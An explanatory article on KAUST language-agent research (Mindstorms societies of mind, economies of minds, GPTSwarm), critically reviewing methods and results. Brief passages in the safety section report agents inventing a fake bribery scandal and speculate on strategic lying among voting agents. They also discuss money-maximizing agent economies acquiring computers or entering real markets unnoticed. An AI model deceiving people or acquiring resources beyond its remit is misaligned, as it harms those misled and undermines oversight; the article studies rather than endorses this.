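# Language-agent research in Schmidhuber's group at KAUST: societies of mind, GPTSwarm and Agent-as-a-Judge

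## The research group and the ideas it started from

Between 2023 and 2025, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and his group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a public research university in Thuwal, Saudi Arabia, published three related papers on systems that combine several language models to solve a task. In the first, the models send one another questions in plain English. The second treats such a system as a graph whose prompts and connections a computer can optimize, and the third uses one such system to grade another's work. Mingchen Zhuge, a doctoral student at KAUST, is the first author of all three.

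A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text that answers prompts in natural language. A neural network is a program built from many simple connected units, and training sets the strengths of the connections, known as weights. A single call to a language model only takes in text and returns text. An agent is a program that calls a language model, often several times and with tools such as web search, to carry out a task. The program determines what goes into each prompt and what happens to each answer.

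Researchers in 2023 had several reasons to put more than one model into such a program. The most obvious was that many language models of the time handled only text, so processing a photograph required a separate network. Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, point to earlier work in which language models and specialised networks together solved tasks that neither could solve alone. But people also combined copies of the same language model. Structured prompting had already improved the models' reasoning. In "chain of thought" the model writes out intermediate steps, and in "tree of thought" a program explores several alternative continuations. Once a program makes many calls for one task, it can easily give them different roles, such as programmer and game designer. Zhuge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *GPTSwarm*, judged that groups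 of agents with such roles often outperform a single agent. They also complained that this approach had produced a growing amount of incompatible code and took a lot of human effort to design prompts and workflows.

### The papers, their authors and their funding

The three papers appeared as follows. NeurIPS and ICML are two of the main conferences in machine learning.

- 2023: the Mindstorms paper came out as a preprint, and *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* was also a contribution to R0-FoMo, a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on learning from few or no examples. The journal *Computational Visual Media* published the later version by Zhuge, Liu and colleagues, *Mindstorms in natural language-based societies of mind*, in 2025.
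- 2024: GPTSwarm came out on 27 February. ICML 2024 selected it for an oral presentation, one of 144 among 9,473 papers according to metauto-ai's *GPTSwarm* page, which hosts the project's software.
- 2024 to 2025: *Agent-as-a-Judge*, by Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), bears the date 18 October 2024. The version of *Agent-as-a-Judge* by Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2025) is in the proceedings of ICML 2025.

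Schmidhuber is best known for co-inventing long short-term memory, a type of neural network for processing long sequences. He directs the AI Initiative at KAUST in Thuwal and is a scientific director of the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research (IDSIA) in Lugano, Switzerland, where he had already worked for many years. Because he holds both posts, the author lists include people from Thuwal and Lugano. By the time of the journal version, the KAUST unit in the byline was the Center of Excellence for Generative AI.

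Schmidhuber's and Zhuge's roles changed from paper to paper. The Mindstorms paper has 26 authors, and according to its contribution statement, Schmidhuber conceived and led the project. Zhuge, one of four equal first authors, coordinated it and ran two of the experiments, on answering questions about images and on describing them. Zhuge had a much larger role in GPTSwarm. He started the project, had the initial idea, led the programming, ran experiments on two of the four benchmarks and drafted the manuscript, while Schmidhuber was a mentor and adviser. Zhuge worked on Agent-as-a-Judge during an internship at Meta, where Changsheng Zhao led the project. Eight of its thirteen authors list Meta AI as their only affiliation, though KAUST built the dataset.

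Zhuge is also the second author of MetaGPT, a system presented at the 2024 ICLR conference in which agents imitate a software company by taking on job roles and following standard operating procedures. MetaGPT is one of the three systems that Zhuge and his co-authors grade in the third paper.

Five other researchers worked on more than one of the three papers. Wenyi Wang, a doctoral student at KAUST, helped write the Mindstorms paper, shared first authorship of GPTSwarm with Zhuge, and was one of the four core contributors to Agent-as-a-Judge. Dylan Ashley, another of those four, had earlier coordinated and helped write the Mindstorms paper. Francesco Faccio, a postdoctoral researcher at IDSIA, also coordinated and helped write the Mindstorms paper, then revised the methods section of GPTSwarm. Louis Kirsch, a doctoral student at IDSIA, worked on the text of both Mindstorms and GPTSwarm and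 helped formalize the graph optimization in GPTSwarm. Dmitrii Khizbullin, who led the engineering at KAUST, worked on GPTSwarm and Agent-as-a-Judge. He had previously co-written CAMEL, a framework for conversations between two role-playing agents, and one of the experiments in the Mindstorms paper comes from it.

Funding came first from Europe and later from Saudi Arabia. The Mindstorms preprint acknowledges an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council and a grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation. GPTSwarm lists a new funder first, the SDAIA-KAUST Center of Excellence in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence, which the university runs jointly with the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), and then the same two grants. In June 2024 SDAIA also invited members of the GPTSwarm team to give a five-hour seminar. Agent-as-a-Judge no longer lists the European and Swiss grants,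 and acknowledges the SDAIA-KAUST centre and KAUST's own Center of Excellence for Generative AI.

### Minsky's society of mind

The phrase "society of mind" comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. He developed the theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from the early 1970s, at first with Seymour Papert, and published it as a book in 1986. Its thesis, as he puts it in the *Prologue*, is that "you can build a mind from many little parts, each mindless by itself."

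The idea of a society of mind grew out of a frustrating robotics project. According to Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, Minsky, Papert and their students spent years in the 1960s working on a machine with a camera and a mechanical hand that was meant to copy structures made of children's building blocks. It took hundreds of small programs. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone, and it also needed knowledge about what sorts of objects were likely to be there. In Edge's *Smart Machines*, Minsky similarly recalls that a program that looked for an object's edges and pieced them together would fail because some edges were hidden, faint, or part of a decoration on the surface. He concluded that no single method would ever be enough and that a mind must be a large collection of different processes. The common view at the time was closer to that of Allen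 Newell, who in 1962 had described a problem solver as a single personality that wanders over its goals like an explorer.

Minsky called the parts "agents", but they are far smaller than the agents in the KAUST papers. Each is about the size of a subroutine in a computer program. Several joined together form an "agency", which can do things that no member can do alone. The most common kind of agent in the theory is the K-line, which only switches on a particular set of other agents, so that a mind returns to a configuration that once solved a similar problem. Larger structures work the same way. When a person recognizes an apple, one agent activates separate agencies for colour, shape and taste, and also calls up what apples cost and where to find them. The meaning of "apple" is spread over all of these, with no central record.

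Minsky's *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology* (1977) already discussed the simplicity of the agents and how it affects communication within a mind. Singh explains that Minsky and Papert thought most agents were too simple to understand each other's languages, and most messages too complicated to pass around, so agents influence each other indirectly. He also warns readers not to picture a human community, because humans are general-purpose while Minsky's agents are narrow specialists.

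The KAUST systems are nearly the reverse of the theory on both points. Their members are large networks, many of them general-purpose language models, and they communicate in full English sentences. They are closer to a committee of people. There is some precedent for this in Minsky's own papers, where an unpublished draft from 1976 describes "sub-persons" in conversation inside one head, but even in that draft no single agent has significant intelligence. The KAUST group took from Minsky the general claim that a combination of modules can reach goals that no module reaches alone. The three papers don't use his detailed mechanisms, which Singh says few people had ever tried to implement.

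### Learning to think

The other source, Schmidhuber's *On Learning to Think* (2015), is more technical and gives an argument for why one network should question another. It is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Schmidhuber divides the work between two recurrent neural networks, which have loops in their wiring that let them keep a memory of earlier inputs. A large one, the world model M, learns to predict what the system will sense next, and so to compress the record of everything it has sensed so far. A small one, the controller C, chooses the actions.

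Schmidhuber had built pairs like this since 1990, but the early controllers used M only as a simulator. To plan, the system simulated possible futures one time step at a time and looked for the one with the most reward. This works badly in a noisy environment and is inefficient even without noise. Someone planning a journey, for example, thinks about the train and the hotel and skips nearly everything in between.

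The 2015 design therefore gives C a freer kind of access. It adds connections from C into M and from M back into C, and it treats these connections as part of C. While C learns, M's weights stay frozen. C can feed sequences of numbers into M, read off the activity that results, and use it or ignore it. Write c and m for the present states of the two networks, s for the present input from the environment, and w_C and w_M for the two sets of weights. In a simplified form of Schmidhuber's notation, the next states are then:

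next c = F(c, m, s, w_C, w_M)

next m = G(c, m, w_M)

F and G are the two networks' update rules. The state c includes the current query, which affects what M does next, and m includes the current answer, which affects what C does next. Only w_C changes during learning, so whatever C learns about asking queries and interpreting answers must be stored in those weights.

Schmidhuber gives the example of a robot that has to put toys into boxes. Suppose M has learned to predict videos of people doing this. The videos show human arms and contain no motor commands for the robot, but M probably has units that respond to typical movements of hands and elbows. A controller that finds out how to activate and read those units may learn the job much faster than one that starts with nothing.

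The argument for "much faster" comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. K(q) is this length for a program q, and K(q | p) is the length when another program p is available as input. If p already contains most of what q needs, K(q | p) is far smaller than K(q). Suppose p solves an old problem, q is a fast solution to a new one, and w is the short program that turns p into q. Schmidhuber considers a universal search, which tests candidate programs systematically, giving priority to short and quick ones. If w is fast and much shorter than q, such a search will generally find w first and solve the new problem much sooner than a search for q from scratch.

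Suppose q is 60 bits long and w is 20 bits long. There are about a billion billion bit strings of q's length and about a million of w's, which is roughly a trillion times fewer. w must also be fast because every test takes running time, and a w that ran a trillion times longer than q would cancel the benefit of the smaller search. In the neural version, M takes the place of p, and C's weights, which hold the queries and the way to read the answers, take the place of w.

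So good questions can be much easier to learn than the task itself. This requires that M contain a good deal of information about C's task, that C be able to get at it quickly through the connections, and that w_C be small compared with w_M. Schmidhuber expects the first condition to hold in many cases, because regularities that help to predict the world should also help in acting on it. That is plausible, but nobody can check it beforehand by calculating K, because no program can compute K in general. Where M contains little useful information, C gains nothing from it. Schmidhuber grants that M may be hard for C to exploit, and that C may end up setting the connections to zero.

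The theory also describes a different search from the one the machine would run. Schmidhuber proposes to train C with evolutionary algorithms or with policy gradients, a family of methods that shift the weights towards choices that earned reward. A smaller space of candidates makes the search easier for these methods but doesn't guarantee that they will find a good one. The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to train M, which may be enormous and usually is for a language model. The 2015 report contains no experiments. It cites a 1,000-fold speed-up in Schmidhuber's earlier work, where a search for programs reused code from previous solutions, but that system did not use recurrent networks.

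### From vectors to sentences

In the 2015 design, a query is a vector, a list of numbers with no meaning outside the two networks. The Mindstorms paper replaces some of the networks with pretrained language models and the vectors with sentences. Zhuge and colleagues call the result a natural-language society of mind, and they extend the information-theory argument to such societies of any size.

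Zhuge and colleagues expect three benefits from having models communicate in natural language. First, members become interchangeable. A controller that has learned to activate particular units in M would have to learn again if someone replaced M, whereas a new language model can replace an old one without changing the interface. This partly addresses Minsky's complaint in *Smart Machines* that two different AI programs could hardly ever be made to cooperate. Second, people can read the messages, and a human expert can join in. Zhuge and colleagues note that each network still turns its questions and answers into vectors internally, so an observer can read the messages between the models but not the computation inside them. Third, natural language has evolved over thousands of years to encode compactly the things humans care about, which should bias the system towards human ways of reasoning.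 This presumably helps more with questions about a photograph than with the joint angles of a robot arm.

Communicating in text has drawbacks too. Schmidhuber's controller could activate an abstract feature inside M directly, without the long input normally needed to trigger it. A sentence can only enter M as a prompt, and only M's output comes back. Text also makes training harder. The usual method traces an error back through the network and adjusts each weight a little. This works with vectors, which change slightly when a weight does, but not across text messages, because words are discrete. The GPTSwarm paper therefore has to optimize by trial and reward.

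The larger change is that the societies in the Mindstorms experiments don't learn to ask questions, at least at first. They are zero-shot systems, meaning that their models work from instructions alone, with no training on the task, as Zhuge and colleagues acknowledge when they turn to reinforcement learning as a future step. The attraction is that nobody needs to train an interface, since both models have already learned English and an English question is, in the terms of the 2015 argument, a very short program for getting information out of M. But that argument was about how much a controller saves while it learns to ask. It doesn't settle whether a language model that has only been instructed to ask questions will ask useful ones, so the group had to find out by experiment.

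## How models solve tasks by questioning one another

In the main experiment of the Mindstorms paper, a society of five models answers questions about photographs. Two are copies of text-davinci-003, a text-only OpenAI language model from 2022. The other three, BLIP2, OFA and mPLUG, are vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text. These small vision models handled language poorly, so Zhuge and colleagues had one language model (the organizer) interview them and the other (the leader) choose the final answer. They call the rounds of questions and answers a "mindstorm".

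### From photograph to answer

The paper's worked example uses a photograph of an airplane and the question "What century were these invented in?", with four answer options. The program goes through four steps.

1. It asks the vision models to describe the image. The description that comes back is "A plane is on the runway at an airport."
2. The organizer receives the question, the options, the description and all earlier questions and answers, with an instruction to write one more question that would help. It asks about the style of the plane, and gets the answers "a jet airplane" and "a united airlines plane". Then it asks for the year of the first powered, controlled flight. One vision model answers "1903" and another "By the first mate". This continues for ten rounds.
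3. The organizer summarizes the exchange in a few sentences. Its summary dates controlled flight to 1903 and leaves out the first mate.
4. The leader receives the original question, the options and the summary, and has to reply with a letter. It picks (b), the twentieth century.

The wrong answer disappears in step 3 even though the prompt asks only for a summary. Zhuge and his co-authors attribute this to the language model's own knowledge, which lets it correct the vision models. (In a footnote, they also dispute 1903, citing a web page by Schmidhuber on early flight.) But the interview was less necessary than the example makes it look. The leader only needed to know that the photograph showed an airplane, which the first description had already included. The date of the first flight is general knowledge, so a vision model is an odd source for it.

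### What the extra rounds bought

The benchmark was A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require both the image and general knowledge. To save time, Zhuge and colleagues used the roughly 1,100 validation questions instead of the 6,700 test questions, although they call the result "test accuracy" in their main text.

| System | Rounds | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, no image | none | 43.79 |
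| BLIP2 alone | none | 44.80 |
| text-davinci-003 with an image caption | none | 54.51 |
| Society with BLIP2 only | 10 | 59.47 |
| Society with OFA only | 10 | 62.11 |
| Society with BLIP2 and OFA | 10 | 65.07 |
| Society with all three vision models | 1 | 55.78 |
| Society with all three vision models | 3 | 64.15 |
| Society with all three vision models | 5 | 66.20 |
| Society with all three vision models | 10 | 67.42 |

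The full society also beat GPV-2, a vision model trained on the task, which scored 60.30%. The vision models' solo scores are a weak point of comparison. BLIP2 with the image scored barely higher than text-davinci-003 without it, and the group suspects that the vision models often replied in words that matched none of the four options. The language model given captions is a better baseline, and the society beat it by 12.9 percentage points.

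With one round, though, the lead is only 1.3 points, or about 14 questions, which could easily be chance. Nearly all of the gain comes from the later rounds, most of it by the third. The rounds also seem to matter more than the number of vision models, since ten rounds with OFA alone did much better than one round with all three. This is some evidence that a language model can ask useful questions without being trained to, which the "learning to think" argument left open. The evidence would be stronger with a control in which the program asks the vision models a fixed list of questions.

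The comparison also uses unequal amounts of computation. Each round takes one call to the organizer and one to each vision model, so ten rounds need more than forty calls per question, while the captioned model needs about two. The group did not try giving the captioned model forty calls as well, for example by generating many captions and answers and taking the most common answer. The 12.9 points therefore reflect the combined effect of questioning and extra computation.

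### Monarchy and democracy

The group calls this arrangement a monarchy because the vision models only answer questions and have no say in the decision. The monarchy scored 66.20%. The group then turned it into a democracy by adding three rights one at a time, with five rounds of questions each time.

- With the right to know, each vision model sees the others' answers from the previous round. Accuracy fell to 64.23%.
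- With the right to change added, each vision model gets the organizer's questions again at the end and may adopt another's answer. Accuracy was 63.15%.
- With the right to execute added as well, the vision models read the summary and vote on the final answer, and a script counts the votes. Accuracy was 63.41%.

Zhuge and colleagues suggest that democracy did worse because models with poor language skills took part in the final decision. Their results fit this explanation poorly, because accuracy had already dropped by three points before the vision models could vote, and it rose by a fraction of a point when they did. The largest drop came when they could only see one another's answers.

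A simple model of conformity might explain that drop. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for comparing groups of agents with single models, supposes that in each round a wrong member switches to the right answer with probability a, and a right member switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the members is right beforehand, the expected change in one round is

(1 − p)a − pb

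This is negative whenever p is above a/(a + b). If a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6, and a group that starts 70% right falls to 65% after one round of discussion, even though members are more easily talked into the right answer than out of it. Nobody has measured a and b for BLIP2 and the other models, so this explanation of the Mindstorms result remains a guess. Some of the drop may also be noise, since the differences are 20 to 35 questions.

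Voting did better on another task, which was to find the moment in a video that answers a question, such as when the camera wearer took something out of a car. The videos came from Ego4D, a collection recorded with head-mounted cameras. Four copies of ChatGPT each received a different part of a narration written by people, and discussed the question. Then either a fifth copy, the editor, decided on a list of timestamps (monarchy) or the four voted (democracy). Zhuge and colleagues ran 192 queries, and the table gives the percentage that each method got right.

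| Method | First guess | Any of five guesses | Any of five, within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random timestamps | 4.69 | 10.42 | 30.21 |
| One agent | 5.21 | 10.42 | 16.15 |
| Four agents and an editor | 6.77 | 19.27 | 25.52 |
| Four agents voting | 8.85 | 18.75 | 28.12 |

On the first guess, voting found 17 moments, the editor 13, the single agent 10 and random guessing 9. A lead of four is weak evidence that voting works better than an editor, and with five guesses the editor was ahead by one. The evidence that a society outperforms one agent is stronger, since both societies nearly doubled the single agent's score with five guesses. But when guesses could miss by up to ten seconds, random timestamps beat all three. The societies overtook chance on that measure only after a script cleaned up their lists and filled gaps with evenly spaced guesses. A second round of discussion did not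 clearly improve the results.

The group argues that voting did better because voters act on their own observations, while an editor has to summarize what others saw and loses details. That is plausible here because each agent had seen a different stretch of the video, unlike in the photograph task, where all three vision models had the same image. The group concedes that it would have to try several voting systems before drawing conclusions about social structure.

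### The other tasks

The five-member society also wrote captions for 310 photographs from *The New York Times*. Each caption was compared with the names of people, places and other entities in the article's first paragraph, and the society scored 20.6 against 11.3 for BLIP2. The society's captions were longer and more specific, which raises scores on this measure, but some of the details were invented. For a photograph of the Icelandic volcano whose ash had grounded flights across Europe, BLIP2 alone produced "a volcano is a volcano that is a volcano", while the society, after ten rounds, wrongly placed the eruption in Hawaii. For a photograph taken after the Haitian earthquake, BLIP2 described a woman walking down a street in the aftermath of a hurricane. The society repeated the mistake about the hurricane and added that the woman was searching for help.

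The largest society improved prompts for the image generator DALL-E 2. Its 129 members were 26 "artists", each made of three copies of ChatGPT and assigned a style such as Cubism, 50 "critics" with professions such as lawyer or truck driver, and a collector. The critics voted on the artists' proposals, and the collector counted the votes. The group judged the images by eye, without a score, found them "more artistic", and called for a systematic evaluation.

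A society of ChatGPT and three copies of BLIP2 rewrote the prompts for Imagine3D, a 3D-model generator, and the average score on four objects fell from 30.3 to 29.1. Zhuge and colleagues count the lower score as better, which is strange for a measure of how closely the images match the text. In the examples shown, a simulated robot explored houses more widely when a "captain" model steered it using another model's reports than when it moved randomly.

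The last experiment uses the CAMEL framework, which Li, Hammoud and colleagues describe in their paper *CAMEL*. A person supplies a rough idea and two roles, and a "task specifier" turns the idea into a concrete task. One agent, the AI user, then gives instructions one at a time, and the other, the AI assistant, answers each with a solution, until the AI user declares the task done. People write prompts only at the start. In early versions, the agents swapped roles, repeated instructions back or fell into endless loops of messages, so the prompts now contain orders like "Never flip roles!" In the Mindstorms paper, a "Python Programmer" and a "Game Developer" wrote a working dice game this way. The version with a task specifier had two dice, a welcome image and a field for the player's name. Li and colleagues found that people and GPT-4 preferred solutions produced by CAMEL's agents to those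 ChatGPT wrote in one go, though this comparison, too, didn't equalize computation.

Zhuge and colleagues list as limits that the societies did not learn, that most were small, that their agents communicated in a rigid order, and that many tasks lacked measurements. They also noticed that prompt wording seriously affected performance and hoped that learning would reduce this dependence. The group's next paper, GPTSwarm, introduced learning for the connections between agents.

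### An economy of minds

To learn from a reward that arrives after many messages, a society must work out which members deserve credit for it. The Mindstorms paper proposes doing this with money. Each member of an "economy of minds" starts with some dollars and has to pay rent and taxes. It can earn money from the environment or by selling other members services such as answering a question or moving a robot. A member that goes bankrupt disappears, while a rich one may create copies or variants of itself and give them part of its wealth. Buyer and seller agree on a contract in plain language, and a legal authority, possibly another language model, checks that it would be enforceable, for example under European Union law.

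The idea is older than language models. In John Holland's 1985 "bucket brigade", rules in a program pass credit to the rules that acted before them, so a late reward travels back along the chain. Schmidhuber built a version for neural networks in 1989. The 2023 proposal adds contracts and courts but includes no experiment.

Researchers mainly at Harvard and MIT later built a system with the same name, though they trace it to the economist Friedrich Hayek and to Eric Baum's earlier program economies. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), all agents run on the same language model and differ only in their prompts, wealth and fixed bids. At each step, the agents that consider themselves relevant enter an auction. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the previous winner and keeps any reward. For example, a planner might win the first step with a bid of 2, which goes to the house,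 and an executor might win the next with a bid of 3 and solve the problem for a reward of 5. The planner would end up 1 ahead and the executor 2 ahead, but if the executor had failed, it would have lost 3. Between tasks, every agent pays rent, those with negative wealth drop out, and variants of rich or bankrupt agents replace them. Each newcomer bids slightly more than its competitors so that it gets at least one chance to act.

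On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, agents restricted to short outputs went from 15.9% to 57.0% in their best run, but their mean score was 43.9%. A single unrestricted agent on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 51.9%. On questions about company filings, the economy's score rose from 45% to 60%, while one agent with all the tools got 45% and a debate among agents got 50%. Changing the rent or the rewards lowered the MATH scores, so the economic rules seem to help. The societies in *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) had only 10 to 17 agents, and a comparison at equal computing budgets is planned but has not been done.

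This tests payment, bankruptcy and offspring, but the agents don't negotiate prices or sign contracts. The case for contracts is theoretical. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives the example of roommates who agree that whoever leaves a mess pays for the next cleaning. Such an agreement can make cooperation worthwhile for someone who doesn't care about the others, which is the kind of member a money-maximizing economy would have.

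### Readable messages, strategic votes and sandboxes

Zhuge and colleagues make three claims about safety. One is that readable messages help people oversee a society, especially as people can state goals and limits in the same language. The captions partly support this, since BLIP2's first description is recorded and a reader can trace the false hurricane to it. But the paper also contains a CAMEL conversation in which an "intelligent agent" and a "gossip columnist" invent a bribery scandal about a politician named John, including nonexistent emails and financial records. The messages are readable, but someone who didn't know the instructions couldn't tell from them whether the story was true or why the agents wrote it.

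The second claim is that voting gives voters a reason to lie. It rests on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s. Under any rule for choosing one winner from three or more possible outcomes, a voter can sometimes do better by misstating their preferences, unless one voter dictates the result. Suppose two voters want A, two want B, and a fifth wants C but prefers B to A. If the fifth votes honestly for C, A and B tie, but a false vote for B elects their second choice. A monarch has no reason to lie in this way, though nothing then checks its biases.

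The theorem shows that strategic voting is possible, but not that language models would do it. The voters in these experiments had little reason to, since they had no competing interests. The group thinks that the transparency of the messages offsets the danger. That seems too hopeful, because agents that manipulate one another would do it through those same messages, and a reader would have to recognize the lie.

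Their third claim is that economies of minds should start in "carefully designed sandboxes". A society that maximizes money may conflict with what people want, and on the open internet its members might run programs that control physical devices or acquire more computers. In the same paper, they anticipate inserting such economies into real markets after trials with fake money, and remark that many traders might not notice. They give no test for deciding when a sandbox trial has gone well enough.

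### Several agents against one, with equal computation

The group later presented the work more cautiously. In the 2023 abstract, Zhuge and colleagues wrote that societies of models overcome the limitations of single language models, and they listed seven kinds of task. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they wrote that the paper "proposes and advocates for" the concept, and they listed three kinds of task.

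Meanwhile, other researchers made the comparison missing from the Mindstorms experiments. Researchers usually test a group of agents against one model that answers once, but a single model also improves if it answers several times and a script takes the most common answer. Choi and colleagues compared all three methods in 2025, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averages their results over 14 pairs of models and benchmarks. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a plain vote among five answers 74.7%. The vote used the five agents' answers from before the debate, so the discussion required more computation and made the result worse.

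Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which several agents beat a single answer. In 53 of them, the agents had no advantage over repeated sampling. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and groups the same number of tokens, the word fragments that models process, for thinking. On questions that require several linked steps, the single agent matched or beat the groups in three model families. They expect groups to catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long input, or when the group can use more tokens.

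Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a theoretical reason for this, proving that messages between agents can add information about the right answer only if some agents have relevant evidence that others lack. If all agents start with the same information, each message is computed from what everyone already had. Discussion may still improve a model's reasoning, but so may any other use of the same computation.

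The Mindstorms society for photographs meets this condition because the organizer and the leader never see the image. The four agents with different parts of a video also meet it. The negative results on debate therefore don't directly apply to these experiments, where members had information that others lacked. But this advantage depended on language models that couldn't take images as input, and Zhuge and colleagues expected that to change with models like GPT-4.

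Splitting evidence among agents doesn't guarantee success either. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran the Hidden Profile test, in which each agent holds different evidence and the group must pool it to find the answer. The debating agents did worse than random guessing among the four options, and worse than a control group whose messages were unrelated to the problem. Anthropic reports a related difficulty with large swarms of its own agents. They specialized successfully when searching for security flaws, where one agent's miss doesn't spoil another's work, but coordination became much harder on software projects in which the agents depended on one another.

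## GPTSwarm: optimizing the prompts and connections of agents

In the Mindstorms experiments, people wrote the prompts and decided which model would question which. With GPTSwarm, Zhuge and colleagues let a program adjust both based on task scores, while the language models stay fixed. They describe every agent as a graph so that the program has something definite to adjust.

### Agents as graphs

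An agent is a graph G = (N, E, F, o):

- N is a set of nodes. Each node is one operation, such as a call to a language model or a web search.
- E is a set of edges, arrows that carry the output of one node to the input of another.
- F holds a routine for each node, meaning the code it runs and, for a call to a model, the prompt.
- o is the output node, whose result is the agent's answer.

The arrows cannot form a cycle, so a program can run the nodes one by one in topological order, where every node comes after all the nodes that feed it. Node n receives the question x and the set z_n of its predecessors' outputs, and computes f_n(z_n, x). In a simple agent, node 1 might turn the question into a search query, node 2 run the search and node 3 write an answer from the results.

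A swarm is a larger graph made from several agents. It keeps all their nodes and internal edges and adds edges between nodes of different agents. Usually one more node collects the agents' answers and selects one, for example by majority vote. The swarm cannot contain cycles either. Two agents that question each other for ten rounds would form a cycle, so a programmer has to write out the rounds as separate nodes.

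### Learning the connections

Six one-node agents and a voting node have 36 possible edges, 30 between the agents and 6 to the vote. Each edge can be present or absent, which gives 2^36 or nearly 69 billion combinations, and testing even one of them costs several calls to a model. Zhuge and colleagues therefore give each possible edge i a probability θ_i and look for the probabilities that produce the best graphs on average:

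maximize E[u(G)] over θ, where G is a random graph drawn from D_θ

Here u(G) is the graph's score on the task and D_θ is the distribution that the probabilities define. To draw a graph, the program starts with the agents' internal edges and goes through the possible extra edges in order. It skips any edge that would create a cycle and includes each of the others with probability θ_i. Then it runs the graph on a problem and records the score.

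REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning rule from 1992, turns the scores into new probabilities. For M sampled graphs, it estimates the gradient, the direction in which the average score rises fastest, as

(1/M) Σ u(G_i) ∇ log p_θ(G_i)

and adds this, times a step size α, to θ. The factor ∇ log p_θ(G_i) is the change in θ that would make graph G_i more likely. Each graph pulls the probabilities towards itself, and a high-scoring graph pulls harder.

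Take a single possible edge with θ = 0.5, a step size of 0.1 and four sampled graphs. Two contain the edge and both score 1. The other two lack it and score 0 and 1. For a graph with the edge, the factor is 1/θ = 2, and for a graph without it, −1/(1 − θ) = −2. The estimate is

(1/4)(1·2 + 1·2 + 0·(−2) + 1·(−2)) = 0.5

so the new probability is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. The 0.5 has a plain meaning here: graphs with the edge scored 1 on average, those without it scored 0.5, and the gradient is the difference.

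With only four samples, the estimate depends heavily on chance. Suppose the edge makes no difference, all four graphs score 1, and three of them happen to contain it. The estimate is then (3·2 − 2)/4 = 1, and the probability rises to 0.6 by chance. A common remedy is to subtract a constant close to the average score from every score. If the constant is 1, the estimate in this example is 0, the correct value. Zhuge and colleagues subtracted 0.4 in their crossword experiment. They also replaced the plain update with Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the size of each step.

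### Learning the prompts

The second method, node optimization, improves the prompt inside each node. Every node has a prompt, a short description of its job and a history of its inputs and outputs. After each run, an "improver" uses all three to write a new prompt. In the paper's example, a node with the prompt "generate Python code" must divide two by one and return an integer. It writes "2 / 1", which in Python produces the float 2.0 (given as 1.0 in the paper) instead of an integer. The improver might then extend the prompt to "generate Python code and pay attention to data types".

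The program updates each node's prompt separately and treats all other prompts as fixed. This keeps the problem manageable, but prompts affect one another. If one node starts producing longer answers, for example, the next node's input changes. Zhuge and colleagues hypothesize that separate updates are enough.

### What the experiments measured

The first test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. Zhuge and colleagues put one, three, five or seven truthful agents in a swarm with an equal number of agents told to lie, and took the majority vote as the swarm's answer. All the agents ran on GPT-4-Turbo. After 200 rounds of edge optimization with four graphs each, the swarms scored roughly as well as a single truthful agent.

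This is a fairly easy test, because the optimizer has access to the correct answers to its training questions and the liars are supposed to lie every time. The optimizer mostly has to identify which voters to disconnect. An agent that is right nine times out of ten and wrong in important cases would be much harder to detect.

The group also tried two earlier methods on the swarm with three truthful agents and three liars. In multi-agent debate, the agents read one another's answers and revise their own. DyLAN also makes agents debate, but rates each agent and removes the lowest-rated ones.

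| Method | Total cost (USD) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent debate | 32.80 | 0.5751 |
| DyLAN | 120.92 | 0.8366 |
| GPTSwarm | 7.14 | 0.8301 |

DyLAN's lead amounts to one question out of 153, at about 17 times the cost. The adversaries also differed slightly, since DyLAN's were allowed to give wrong answers while GPTSwarm's had to "answer a lie".

A swarm of identical truthful agents could at best match one of them. The group therefore also tried seven agents with different roles, drawn from a list that includes botanist, sommelier and cybersecurity expert. The optimized swarm beat the single agent by 2.1 percentage points, plus or minus 1.1, or about three questions. The group did not compare the swarm with a plain vote among seven answers from the same agent, which might have gained as much.

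The crossword experiment is a better test of whether connections matter. The puzzles are five by five, and the swarm combines three known types of agent: tree of thought, chain of thought and Reflexion, in which a critic comments on a first attempt. The score is the share of correct words in the best solution the swarm returns. All results below come from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Swarm | Score | Standard error |
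|---|---|---|
| Best of the three agents, working separately | 0.320 | 0.042 |
| Random connections, each with probability 10% (starting point) | 0.465 | 0.051 |
| Random connections, each with probability 12.5% | 0.510 | 0.055 |
| Learned connections | 0.575 | 0.028 |
| Learned connections, then node optimization | 0.668 | 0.006 |

The third row is a sensible control because a swarm with more connections usually does more computation, and random graphs at 12.5% have as many edges on average as the learned ones, about 33. Learning improves on this control by 0.065, about the same as the standard error of that gain. The results are therefore strong evidence that agents should exchange solutions but weak evidence that it matters which ones are connected. The group also used the same 20 puzzles for optimization and evaluation, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new puzzles. With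 GPT-4-Turbo, one of the learned distributions scored 0.800, compared with 0.668 for tree of thought alone.

The main test of node optimization used HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. The agent writes a program, runs the tests given in the problem and tries again if one fails. The improver added up to four worked examples from problems the agent had already solved, instead of rewording instructions. It kept a new set of examples only if the set improved results on the node's ten latest inputs. Accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.88, a large gain for a simple method, but the group evaluated on the whole dataset, including the problems that had supplied the examples.

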